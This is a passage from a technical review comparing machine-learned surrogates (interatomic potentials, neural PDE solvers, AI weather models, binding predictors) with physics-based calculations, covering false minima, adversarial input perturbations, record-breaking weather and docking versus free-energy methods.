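A learned potential can also be wrong about which structures are stable. A false minimum is an arrangement where the learned energy is lower than at any nearby arrangement, although DFT has no minimum there. Relaxation can stop at a false minimum and return a structure that doesn't exist.

In *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials*, Parackal, Armiento and Trybel (2026) looked for false minima by mapping the energy as they varied two atomic coordinates and kept the crystal's symmetry fixed. For one structure of AlTiN₃, the potential MACE-MPA-0 had a minimum that neither DFT nor the other MACE models had, and relaxation got stuck in it. But every potential found the correct minimum for W₂N₃, a recently synthesized compound absent from the training data, so unfamiliar chemistry alone doesn't make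 a potential fail.

Carbon is a demanding test because its atoms bond in several ways. In *Challenging Atomistic Foundation Models on Disordered Carbons*, Hart, Brookes and colleagues (2026) compared six potentials with DFT on more than 13,000 structures, including liquids, isolated clusters and graphene oxide. UMA's force errors were about 10% of the typical force for liquid and amorphous carbon, but about 400% for isolated clusters. The UMA model tested has separate output settings for different kinds of material, and the comparison used the one for inorganic solids.

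They then pulled two carbon atoms apart and squeezed and stretched whole crystals of graphene and diamond. For the pair of atoms, UMA was accurate near the normal bond length but had two false minima, at 2.2 and 4.1 ångströms. Diamond's energy should keep rising steeply under strong compression, but in UMA, MatterSim and MACE-MH-1 it eventually fell, so squeezing the atoms together would make a structure appear more stable.

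How much such a flaw matters depends on the use. Hart and colleagues ran four of the potentials through simulations that melt carbon, cool it quickly and reheat it to form a porous solid. All 35 runs per potential with pure carbon finished. With oxygen and hydrogen added, the results differed:

| Potential | Completed runs out of 35 |
|---|---|
| MACE-MH-1 | 35 |
| ORB-v3 | 33 |
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 25 |
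| MACE-OMAT-0 | 18 |

MACE-MH-1 did best despite its flaw under compression, because simulations at ordinary pressure are unlikely to cross the large energy barriers around the flawed region. A search that can propose any arrangement of atoms can reach that region without crossing them. The force errors didn't predict which runs would fail. MACE-MP-0b3 had similar errors for graphite-like and diamond-like carbon, yet all its runs failed at the two highest densities, where diamond-like bonding becomes more common. All four potentials still produced porous carbon whose pore sizes and distances between atoms roughly matched experiment.

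Fine-tuning a learned potential can introduce a flaw or worsen a mild one. In *FIRE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MACE-MPA-0 for six battery materials. On ordinary test structures, their model for a sodium battery had errors of only 0.5 meV per atom in energy and 19 meV per ångström in force. They then simulated a layer of the electrolyte Na₃SbS₄ between two layers of sodium metal. The structure collapsed within about 50 femtoseconds, and some sodium atoms ended up 1.11 ångströms apart. In DFT, an isolated pair of sodium atoms has its lowest energy at a separation of 3.14 ångströms.

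The cause was missing repulsion between atoms at very short distances. The energy should rise steeply when two atoms come that close, but the fine-tuning data contained few such structures. For seven pairs of elements across the other five materials, the fine-tuned models reproduced only 8 to 72% of the energy rise that DFT computes. The original potential reproduced 64 to 93% for six of the pairs. All 57 simulations of the bulk materials finished without a collapse, so they did not reveal the problem.

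Liu and colleagues could find the flaw without DFT by pushing pairs of atoms together in the model and checking whether the energy rose. Their first repair, with 220 new DFT-labelled structures, created a false minimum for sodium. A second set of 260 structures removed it without changing the accuracy on ordinary structures. The repaired model passed every stress test but failed in all 30 attempts to simulate the full battery interface.

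### When a wrong minimum traps DFT as well

A common defence of surrogates is that DFT will correct their mistakes later. In *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Charged Point Defects*, Wang, Mosquera-Lois and Walsh (2026) tested this for a missing antimony atom in the semiconductor Sb₂Se₃. The vacancy can have any of five charges, from −3 to +1, and the atoms around it settle differently for each.

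They compared four potentials (MACE-MH-1, MACE-MPA-0, GRACE-2L-OMAT and MatterSim) with DFT using the PBE functional, the same level of theory as the potentials' training data. For each charge, DFT and the potentials started from the same set of distorted structures, and each method's lowest-energy result counted as its answer. A potential's structure matched if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms and their DFT positions was within 0.1 ångströms.

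Of 20 combinations of potential and charge, 2 matched the DFT structure. Most of the others were off by 0.2 to 0.4 ångströms. In DFT, three selenium atoms in the neutral vacancy bond into a bent chain with an angle of 110 degrees. The potentials either left the atoms close to their places in the perfect crystal or stopped at a false minimum with an angle near 99 degrees. Wang and colleagues consider the two matches accidental, because for those charges the correct structure happens to resemble the undistorted one the potentials tend to produce. The learned energy surfaces were also flatter than DFT's, so this softening persists in newer potentials, at least for this defect.

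They then used DFT to relax the lowest-energy structures from MACE-MH-1 and MatterSim again. Each potential's structures reached the DFT answer for only two of the five charges. One of these four matches was already there before the DFT relaxation, so DFT corrected three of the nine wrong structures and left six in other minima.

DFT worked correctly in these runs. Relaxation lowers the energy from the starting structure to a nearby minimum, and the surrogate had supplied a starting structure that led to the wrong minimum. A project that prepares structures with a learned potential and confirms them with DFT can therefore produce a converged DFT result for the wrong structure. If the claim is about a defect's structure or energy, the final check should also start from structures that didn't come from the surrogate.

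Two potentials that take the charge as input also missed the DFT minima for the neutral and −3 states, probably because their training data lacked such defects. Wang and colleagues succeeded on a different defect, a missing selenium atom, by training a new model with both the charge and about 2,300 structures from DFT calculations. The model found the correct structure in all five charge states tested, to within 0.05 ångströms. However, it failed on a neutral vacancy at the crystal's other type of selenium site, where its energies were off by more than 0.2 eV.

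### The UMA audit

The best evidence for learned potentials on new inputs comes from molecules that attract each other without forming ordinary chemical bonds. *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested UMA, with its output setting for molecules, on 5,567 pairs of such molecules. The test scored both UMA and DFT against a reference that was mostly coupled-cluster theory, a quantum-mechanical method more accurate than DFT.

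For each pair, the team used UMA to search for the best arrangement of the two molecules, relax it and calculate the binding energy. They then calculated DFT energies for UMA's final structure with the atoms fixed, and afterward relaxed that structure with DFT. They also used UMA to calculate only the energy of the reference structure. The table shows average absolute errors in kcal/mol (1 kcal/mol is about 43 meV for the whole pair). A difference of 1 or 2 kcal/mol can determine which molecule goes on to a laboratory test.

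| Pairs | UMA throughout | DFT energy at UMA's structure | After DFT relaxation | UMA at the reference structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| Ionic hydrogen bonds | 8.53 | 8.04 | 4.90 | 0.34 |
| Charged protein fragments | 10.94 | 11.66 | 10.6 to 12.2 | 0.14 |

For neutral pairs, replacing UMA's energy with DFT's didn't reduce the error. Relaxing the structure with DFT reduced it slightly but took about four times as much computing time in total. Given the reference structure, UMA was almost as accurate as the best DFT method tested, which had an error of 0.12. So most of UMA's error on neutral pairs came from the structure, and hardly any from the energy it assigned to a given structure. Some of the reference structures may have been in UMA's training data, and the public records don't allow a full check. The result is therefore good evidence about where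 the error comes from, but weaker evidence that UMA would do as well on new molecules.

The errors in the two rows of charged pairs have different causes. For the protein fragments, most of the error comes from the test's design rather than from the surrogate. The reference structures come from crystals, where the surrounding protein holds the fragments in place. In isolation the fragments move, and every method that relaxed them, including DFT, had an error of 10.6 to 12.2.

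The surrogate does make errors on the ionic hydrogen bonds, mostly in its search for a structure. When UMA started from the reference structure, relaxation changed the binding energy by only 1.77 kcal/mol. UMA's search often led to a worse arrangement, which DFT relaxation only partly corrected, as with the vacancies. On a sample of 50 pairs, DFT relaxation had an error of 5.12 kcal/mol starting from UMA's structure and 1.94 kcal/mol starting from the reference.

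On a further set of 981 charged pairs, UMA's average error was 22.9 kcal/mol, and 68% of its predictions were off by more than 10 kcal/mol. Relaxing UMA's structures with DFT reduced the average error to 2.6 kcal/mol, so this approach sometimes works very well. In their audit, Ding and colleagues recommend DFT for small charged systems whether or not UMA's result looks suspicious.

Not every learned potential is as accurate as UMA at the reference structure. MACE-OMol, which also handles molecules, had an error of 8.4 kcal/mol on the charged pairs even there.

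### Where DFT is weak

DFT is also inaccurate for some of the same materials. Common functionals such as PBE spread electrons over too many atoms. This delocalization error matters most in transition-metal oxides, where an extra electron often settles on one metal atom and pushes the neighbouring oxygen atoms away. The electron and the distortion around it form a small polaron, which affects how well a battery electrode or a catalyst works.

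Researchers often correct for delocalization by adding a Hubbard U, an energy penalty that favours whole electrons on particular atoms. They have to choose its size, and that choice can determine the result. Korostelev, Žguns and Klyukin (2026), in *Can Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials Capture Small Polarons?*, added a hydrogen atom, which donates one electron, to titanium dioxide. With U below about 2.3 eV, DFT spread the electron over many titanium atoms. Above that, the electron settled on one atom, forming a polaron. Each calculation gives a definite answer about whether a polaron forms, but its output doesn't show which U is right.

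Learned potentials inherit the choice of U made in their training data. The Materials Project applies no U to titanium, and all four potentials tested lost the polaron within a few relaxation steps, even when they started from the correct distorted structure. For iron, the training data includes a U of 5.3 eV. In an iron oxide, the potentials UMA and MatRIS kept the polaron, while CHGNet and MACE-MPA lost it. But UMA gave the structure with the polaron an energy 297 meV higher than the one without, whereas DFT with the same U strongly favours the polaron.

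In nickel oxide and two other oxides, neither UMA nor DFT with the Materials Project's settings produced a polaron. Korostelev and colleagues note that DFT generally needs a larger U or a more computationally demanding hybrid functional to produce one in such materials. Checking UMA against DFT with the Materials Project's settings would therefore have shown agreement, but both could be wrong.

Applying U selectively also makes the training data inconsistent. According to *Better without U*, the Materials Project applies the U correction to certain metals only when the simulated cell contains oxygen or fluorine. Adding one oxygen atom to a piece of metal can therefore move the calculation to a higher energy surface. Potentials trained on MPtrj, Alexandria or OMat24 learn from both surfaces as if they were one.

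Some electronic effects barely move the atoms, so a potential that learns from atomic positions can hardly detect them. *Bond, orbital and spin order in d4/d6/d7 perovskite oxides* (2026) tested MACE and CHGNet on three oxides chosen for this reason, including one whose electronic order does not change the structure. According to a summary from Questaal (2026), an electronic-structure software project, a potential's accuracy in such materials depends entirely on how strongly the electronic change is tied to a distortion of the crystal.

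DFT searches on their own can also miss the lowest-energy structure. For the neutral selenium vacancy, only 2 of 14 starting distortions led Wang and colleagues to the lowest minimum they found with DFT. A standard shortcut, searching with a hybrid functional on a coarse sampling mesh, found only a higher minimum. A learned potential trained on many PBE calculations and a few hybrid ones found a minimum 0.02 eV lower, and a converged hybrid calculation confirmed it.

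### Visible and hidden failures

A failure does less damage if the user can see it. The table sorts the main cases by what the user would see.

| Oracle | Failure | What the user sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Electron calculation doesn't converge | No result, or a warning | Already visible |
| DFT | Electron spread over too many atoms | A converged energy | Another U or a hybrid functional |
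| DFT | Relaxation ends in a higher minimum | A converged structure | More starting structures |
| Learned potential | Atoms collapse together | Impossible distances | Already visible |
| Learned potential | False minimum or wrong defect structure | A relaxed structure with small forces | DFT from independent starting structures |
| Learned potential | Barrier too low | An ordinary-looking number | DFT along the same path |

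DFT provides a warning sign that learned potentials lack, because its electron calculation has to reach self-consistency and sometimes fails to on a strange structure. In the UMA audit, Ding and colleagues recorded such failures as missing values, while their UMA procedure returned a binding energy for all 5,567 pairs. Parackal and colleagues mention several studies in which a learned potential settled on an unphysical structure for which the DFT relaxation didn't converge. Such a failure doesn't prove that a structure is unphysical, because DFT can also fail to converge on a real one.

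The worst failures of learned potentials are visible too. Sodium atoms 1.11 ångströms apart are clearly wrong, and a simple distance check catches them automatically. The wrong vacancy structures in Sb₂Se₃ are more dangerous because they have normal bond lengths and small remaining forces, and an angle of 99 degrees looks as plausible as one of 110. A single DFT calculation at the surrogate's final structure can help by showing whether DFT forces remain on the atoms. In the audit, those forces were about four times as large for charged pairs as for neutral ones. But small DFT forces would only confirm that the structure is at a DFT minimum, which may be the wrong one.

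For a claim about polarons, DFT's failure is as hard to notice as a learned potential's, but a DFT user can change the assumption that causes it. Someone checking whether an electron settles on a titanium atom can run the calculation at U = 2 eV and again at 3 eV, see the answer reverse, and know that DFT at this level can't determine whether the claim is true. Most learned potentials don't let the user change U, because its value was fixed when their training data was generated.

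## Neural PDE solvers under perturbed and extreme inputs

Critics of neural PDE solvers worry about two kinds of input. One is a slightly altered ordinary input, which might make the network's output differ sharply from that of the numerical solver it imitates. The other is a naturally extreme input, such as a storm stronger than any in the training data. Tests of both are easy to misread because the correct answer changes with the input.

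### Measuring error at a changed input

Let F be the surrogate, G the solver, x an input and d a change to it. Double bars give the size of the difference between two outputs, taken over the whole field. A tester can then calculate three losses:

- L₁ = ‖F(x+d) − F(x)‖, how far the surrogate's output moves
- L₂ = ‖F(x+d) − G(x)‖, how far its new output is from the solver's old one
- L₃ = ‖F(x+d) − G(x+d)‖, how far its new output is from the solver's new one

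Only L₃ measures the surrogate's error at the new input. L₂ holds the correct answer fixed, which makes sense for classifying images, because changing a few pixels in a photo of a cat shouldn't change the label. Sun argues in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) that this assumption fails for PDEs, and that testers can avoid it by using the solver to calculate the new answer.

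Suppose the solver computes G(x) = 10x and the input moves from 1 to 1.1, so the correct output moves from 10 to 11. One surrogate returns 10x + 0.1. Another returns 10 for every input, which is exactly right at x = 1.

| Surrogate | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x + 0.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first surrogate's error stays at 0.1 while the second's grows from 0 to 1, yet judged by L₁ or L₂, the first looks fragile and the second perfectly robust.

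The first surrogate has the same slope as the solver, so their outputs change together, but the second has a slope of 0 where the solver's is 10. For whole fields, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian replaces the slope. A good surrogate's Jacobian should match the solver's, whether the solver's is small or large.

Sun also proposes a quick local measure, the rate at which half the squared error starts to grow in the worst direction. It equals ‖Jᵀe‖, where e is the current error and J is the surrogate's Jacobian minus the solver's. In Sun's experiments, it predicted the damage from small attacks better than the size of J alone. But the measure is zero wherever the surrogate is exactly right, because e is zero there, even if a small step would create a large error. This happens with the stuck surrogate at x = 1, where a step of 0.1 creates an error of 1.

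L₃ is reliable only if the solver is right at the new input. If the change adds ripples too fine for the solver's grid, some of the difference may be the solver's numerical error. A run on a finer grid would reveal this.

### Attacks that rerun the solver

Sun attacked Fourier neural operators, a common design, on three standard problems. Burgers' equation models a one-dimensional fluid that forms steep fronts, Darcy flow describes steady seepage through a porous material, and the Navier–Stokes problem models a swirling two-dimensional fluid. An optimizer changed each input, within a fixed budget, to maximize one of the three losses. Sun then ran the solver on the changed input to find the true error, L₃. The table gives the average L₃ at the largest budget, and its figures are comparable only within a row.

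| Problem | Attack maximized L₁ | Attack maximized L₂ | Attack maximized L₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy flow | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes | 191 | 89 | 325 |

A tester who used the wrong loss for the attacks could miss most of the error. On Burgers' equation, an eightfold increase in the budget raised the true error from 0.13 to 0.73 under L₃ attacks but left it almost unchanged, at about 0.10, under L₁ attacks.

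In one Navier–Stokes example, the attack increased the difference between surrogate and solver from 34.82 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6. These are absolute differences, so they don't show how large the error was relative to the flow. But the solver ran on the same changed input, so physical sensitivity alone can't explain why the surrogate failed to follow it.

This is good evidence that a neural PDE solver can have large errors close to inputs it handles well. It shows little about how often ordinary noise or measurement error would produce such an input, because the optimizer used the solver to search for the worst case.

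### What the heat-exchanger study measured

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies surrogates that predict pressure and velocity at 3,977 points in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs describing the incoming flow and the heating of the wall. A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a real machine and estimates conditions that its sensors can't measure directly. Four architectures, trained on 1,236 flow simulations, had average errors between 1.3% and 1.5% on 310 others.

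For each test case, an automated search changed a few inputs to move the prediction as far as possible. The middle columns show how often changing three inputs moved the prediction by more than 30%. The last column gives the largest movement found when changing up to ten inputs.

| Architecture | Search, three inputs | Random changes, three inputs | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 13.1% | 0.3% | 38.3% |
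| NOMAD | 22.6% | 0.0% | 47.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 25.2% | 1.9% | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 94.5% | 1.0% | 62.8% |

The paper's summary presents these results as a rise in error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. But the 1.5% is the surrogate's difference from the solver, while the higher figures are L₁, the difference between the surrogate's predictions at the changed and original inputs. The paper's formula defines them this way, and the paper explains the 62.8% worst case as a difference from the clean prediction. It describes no solver runs at the changed inputs.

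Some of that movement may be correct, because a real heat exchanger would also respond to large changes in its inputs. The search could set an altered input to any value within one standard deviation of its training average, which could be more than two standard deviations from its starting value. The comparison with random changes doesn't rule this out, since a large true response might also require a particular combination of inputs.

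Roy and colleagues also prove that a surrogate close to the true operator in both value and slope must share its sensitivity to input changes. They call this an impossibility result because better accuracy can't remove the vulnerability. But a surrogate that matched the solver's values throughout the tested range would have an L₃ of zero. The theorem shows that an accurate surrogate's output must change when the true solution does, which is what a user would want.

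The differences between architectures provide some evidence of error, because all four were about equally accurate on the original test cases and the true flow has only one response to a given change. The search moved S-DeepONet's prediction by as much as 62.8%, but never moved MIMONet's by more than 38.3%. If MIMONet's prediction can't move much further than that, the two predictions at S-DeepONet's worst-case input must differ by more than 20%, so at least one must be wrong by about 10% or more. That is several times the usual error, but far less than 62.8%.

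The study therefore shows that models with similar test accuracy can respond very differently to changed inputs. It doesn't show that 94.5% of the cases had errors above 30%. Rerunning the solver could test that claim. Each simulation took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, so 310 simulations would take about 10 to 19 days on one such machine.

### Retraining on the solver's new answers

The main defence is to find inputs where the surrogate does badly, run the solver on them, and train the network on the results. In Sun's version, the current network is attacked in each round and then trained on the attacked inputs. This cut the extra error a new attack could cause by 67% on Burgers' equation and 82% on Darcy flow, compared with the original network. Retraining on L₃ attacks gave the largest reduction of any method tested on either problem.

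Sun trained another network on randomly changed inputs but kept the solver's answers for the original inputs. On Burgers' equation, attacks then increased this network's error 4.7 times as much as they increased the untreated network's, probably because it had learned to ignore input changes that affect the solution. The same training caused no such harm on Darcy flow.

On Darcy flow, retraining against L₃ attacks improved the network's accuracy on shifted inputs but could reduce it on inputs like those in the original training data. On Burgers' equation, training on L₃ attacks gave the lowest worst-case error on unfamiliar inputs, but training on randomly changed inputs with newly computed solver solutions gave the lowest on familiar ones. For Navier–Stokes, memory and time limited Sun to six rounds, after which error had fallen on 1,015 of 1,442 test datasets. None of the experiments covered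 three-dimensional flow or a change in the governing equation.

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) propose a defence that follows from the heat-exchanger study, but test it on Burgers' equation. This time they ran the solver at the perturbed inputs, so the results measure L₃, as a percentage. The defence adds training data where the network is weak and filters the input before the main network processes it. The filter compresses and reconstructs the input, which removes some fine detail. Each method could use 600 solver runs.

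| Method | Error on clean inputs | Error on perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random perturbations added to the data | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Filter only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Targeted data only | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Targeted data and filter | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Combining both parts reduced the error on perturbed inputs by 93% and improved accuracy on clean ones. The largest perturbations were 30 to 60% as high as the input's typical peak.

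The error in the last row is lower on perturbed inputs than on clean ones, which looks odd. A search that maximized this error on the same test cases could always leave the input unchanged, so it should never find an error below the clean figure. The attack may have used different test cases or maximized something else, so 0.83% may not be the worst error an attack could cause. The team also ran each method only once and used the same type of attack for training and testing.

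The filter may suit Burgers' equation unusually well because viscosity smooths out fine ripples, so the solver's answer depends little on them. Where small details do affect the outcome, a filter could make a surrogate look robust by preventing it from responding to them.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

AI weather models provide the best tests on naturally extreme inputs. These networks predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead and repeat the step to forecast further. Most learn from ERA5, a reanalysis that blends observations with simulation, using data that starts in 1979. Researchers therefore compare them with physics-based forecasts and judge both against a reanalysis, an operational estimate of the atmosphere's state, or direct observations.

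Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no samples with a tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all of those strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

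Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 corresponds to about 970 hPa in ERA5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from each version trained on strong storms fell below that level. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa. When forecasts began after a storm had already become stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

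This version would have wrongly rejected the claim that Lee would reach Category 5, without any sign of trouble. It was about as accurate as the other versions on ordinary global weather. Checking the physical balance between wind and pressure wouldn't have distinguished it from the version trained on all the data either, since that version also violated the balance near the storm's centre.

The model partly generalized from one region to another. When the team removed strong storms in either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic from the training data, the network still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, though less accurately than with the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, although their pressures were just as low, because different physical processes drive them. A storm that sets a record in its region therefore isn't necessarily outside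 the range of the network's training data, which may include similar storms from other regions.

Newer models have become much better at forecasting cyclones, but mainly at predicting where storms go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents a range of possible outcomes. In 2025, the AI model FGN predicted positions better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds for the first several days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

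The weak winds come partly from ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would do the same. Both AI models had further training on ECMWF's operational estimates, which have stronger winds, but their wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's.

Physics-based models solve the same equations for a record storm as for any other, but a coarse grid blurs the small region where a cyclone's winds are strongest. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, concludes that neither physics-based nor learned global models are likely to predict intensity well without adjustment.

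Adjustment can work well, though. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a simple correction to an AI forecast. Its predictions of wind speed and central pressure became competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead, even for storms that intensified rapidly. The uncorrected forecast must therefore have contained useful information about intensity, but this result doesn't show that a correction would work for storms stronger than any in the data used to fit it.

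*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined cyclones from 2020 to 2024 and found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than numerical models overall, but worse for rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models on weather that broke local records. The models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. ECMWF's physics-based forecast did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models are structurally limited in how well they can extrapolate.

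*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. The three models were deterministic, meaning that each gave a single forecast. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40°C, but researchers who look only at days when the record was broken will find it 2°C too low every time.

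This objection doesn't apply to the FourCastNet experiment. All versions had the same training objective and were tested on the same storms, but only the version trained without strong cyclones failed to predict them.

To test extrapolation more fairly, Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land weather in 2022, two to ten days ahead. They scored forecasts for every day, which penalized false alarms as well as missed records. The AI ensembles did better against ERA5 on record heat and cold at almost every lead time and size of record. For heat, their advantage grew as the records became more extreme, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many very large records. For wind, the advantage shrank for larger records and longer lead times.

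Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that the AI models did better in every region and at every lead time they examined. They confirmed this with weather station measurements, so the result doesn't depend on ERA5. This check matters because Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reference dataset could reverse the ranking of deterministic models.

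The choice of score can also reverse which model ranks higher. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the physics-based forecast predicts record-breaking events much more often than deterministic AI models. It usually scores better when the evaluation includes only events that happened, while the AI models generally score better when false alarms count more heavily than misses. As oracles for the claim that a record will be broken, the physics-based model would tend toward false accepts and the AI models toward false rejects.

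Much of that difference comes from calibration, which users can correct. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to each forecast. GraphCast and FuXi, two of the three AI models from the earlier dispute, then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even for record-breaking events.

Together, these results make a general failure on extreme weather unlikely, at least for heat and cold. But most local records in 2022 probably resembled weather from other places in the models' training data. The FourCastNet experiment removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from the training data, and nobody has yet repeated it with one of the newer ensembles.

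### When the surrogate moves too little

Tiny, small-scale disturbances in the atmosphere can grow and spread until they alter the weather across whole continents. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, made very small changes to the starting conditions of physics-based and AI models. The resulting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but much more slowly in the AI models.

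The AI models respond too little to a change that should matter, which would make them look robust by L₁. This is a milder version of the problem with the surrogate stuck at 10. The AI models do have some sensitivity, and larger changes grow at similar rates in both kinds of model.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing sensitivity to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. They compared published versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the rapid growth of small perturbations. The one-hour version had growth closer to that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

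A surrogate can respond very differently from a numerical model to a small change in the input and still predict the real weather better. The numerical model may be right about how fast errors grow, but it also amplifies the errors in its own starting data. The surrogate's lower sensitivity can be an advantage when checking a claim about next week's temperatures, but it gives the wrong answer about how quickly a tiny disturbance spreads, so the numerical model is the better oracle for that kind of claim.

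Chaos also limits what L₃ can show. Two runs of the same solver from almost identical starting points eventually diverge. After that, a large difference between one surrogate run and one solver run doesn't prove that the surrogate is wrong, so testers have to compare the full range of outcomes from many runs, as the ensemble studies did.

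## Molecular properties learned from measurements or computed from physics

Models that predict whether a molecule dissolves in water or damages the liver usually learn from laboratory results, not from a simulator. People who prefer surrogates argue that such a model can be a better check than a physics calculation because it doesn't inherit a simulator's errors. People who prefer simulators reply that the model is reliable only for molecules similar to those chemists have already tested.

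Many of these properties can't practically be computed from physics, which leaves a learned predictor or a laboratory test. Solubility can in principle be calculated from the difference between a molecule's free energy in its crystal and in water, but an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in that difference changes the predicted solubility tenfold. Toxicity depends on how a body absorbs a molecule, breaks it down and reacts to the products, and nobody has equations for that whole process.

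Laboratory tests can disagree too. For example, the IC50, the drug concentration that halves a protein's activity, depends on the conditions of the test.

Binding strength is the best property for comparing the two approaches, because researchers can either train a model on measurements of it or calculate it from physics. At room temperature, each tenfold increase in binding strength corresponds to about 1.4 kcal/mol of free energy.

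### Docking and free-energy calculations

Docking estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, starting from the protein's three-dimensional structure and a known pocket in it. The software generates many shapes that the molecule can bend into, places each in the pocket in many positions, and scores every placement with a simple formula that rewards good contacts and penalizes overlapping atoms. The best score serves as the estimate. Docking is fast because it usually holds the protein still and doesn't simulate the surrounding water.

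These shortcuts make docking a weak oracle for binding strength. *ToolMol* (2026) compared docking with a far more demanding free-energy calculation on 32 known compounds for the protein c-MET, and docking accounted for only 9% of the variation. Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?*, made small random edits to starting molecules, with 30 docking runs per search. These edits improved the docking score by an average of 1.11 kcal/mol, more than an agent based on the language model gpt-4o-mini did. Taken literally, this improvement means that random changes increased binding strength sixfold, so a better docking score is poor evidence that a designed change worked.

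Free-energy perturbation (FEP) simulates the moving atoms of the protein, the molecule and the water around them. Simulating two molecules, A and B, as each binds would take too long. Instead, the software gradually turns A into B through a series of artificial intermediates, once in water and once in the protein's pocket. Free energy depends only on the start and end points, so

ΔG(B binds) − ΔG(A binds) = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

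Suppose turning A into B costs 3.0 kcal/mol in water and 1.6 in the protein. The difference is −1.4, so B binds about ten times as strongly. For each small step between intermediates, the free-energy change is

ΔG = −kT ln⟨exp(−ΔU/kT)⟩

where ΔU is the change in a snapshot's energy when the next intermediate replaces the current one, and the angle brackets mean an average over snapshots from the simulation. Rare snapshots with a low ΔU can dominate this average, so a simulation too short to reach them gives the wrong answer. A variant called absolute FEP makes a single molecule gradually disappear, which gives its binding strength without a second molecule for comparison.

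FEP can therefore have numerical error from too little sampling. It also has modelling error because it calculates forces with a force field, an approximate formula with fitted parameters. It needs a good starting structure too. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, predicted structures that look acceptable can fail in the commercial program FEP+ because slightly misplaced atoms create energy barriers that the simulation can't easily cross.

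An automated system can also run a physics calculation too briefly to be useful. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that follows up learned predictions with absolute free-energy calculations. It fixes the main simulation length at 10 picoseconds to limit computation. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a different physics-based method, with 25 simulations per compound, each 1,000 times as long. Ten picoseconds gives a protein little time to adjust to a new molecule, so the result deserves much less trust than FEP's reputation suggests.

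### How Boltz-2 predicts binding

Boltz-2 (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known network that predicts both structure and binding strength. The user supplies the protein's sequence and a line of text specifying the molecule's atoms and bonds. The network first predicts where all the atoms sit when the two are together. A second part then uses these positions and the network's internal description of each pair of components to estimate the probability that the molecule binds and how strongly it would bind.

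The second part of Boltz-2 was trained on about 1.2 million measured binding values for roughly 600,000 compounds, and on yes-or-no results from large screens. Because laboratories measure binding differently, training gave more weight to differences between molecules in the same experiment than to absolute values. Boltz-2 is therefore better suited to checking the claim "A binds more strongly than B" than a claim about A's exact binding strength.

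### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar targets

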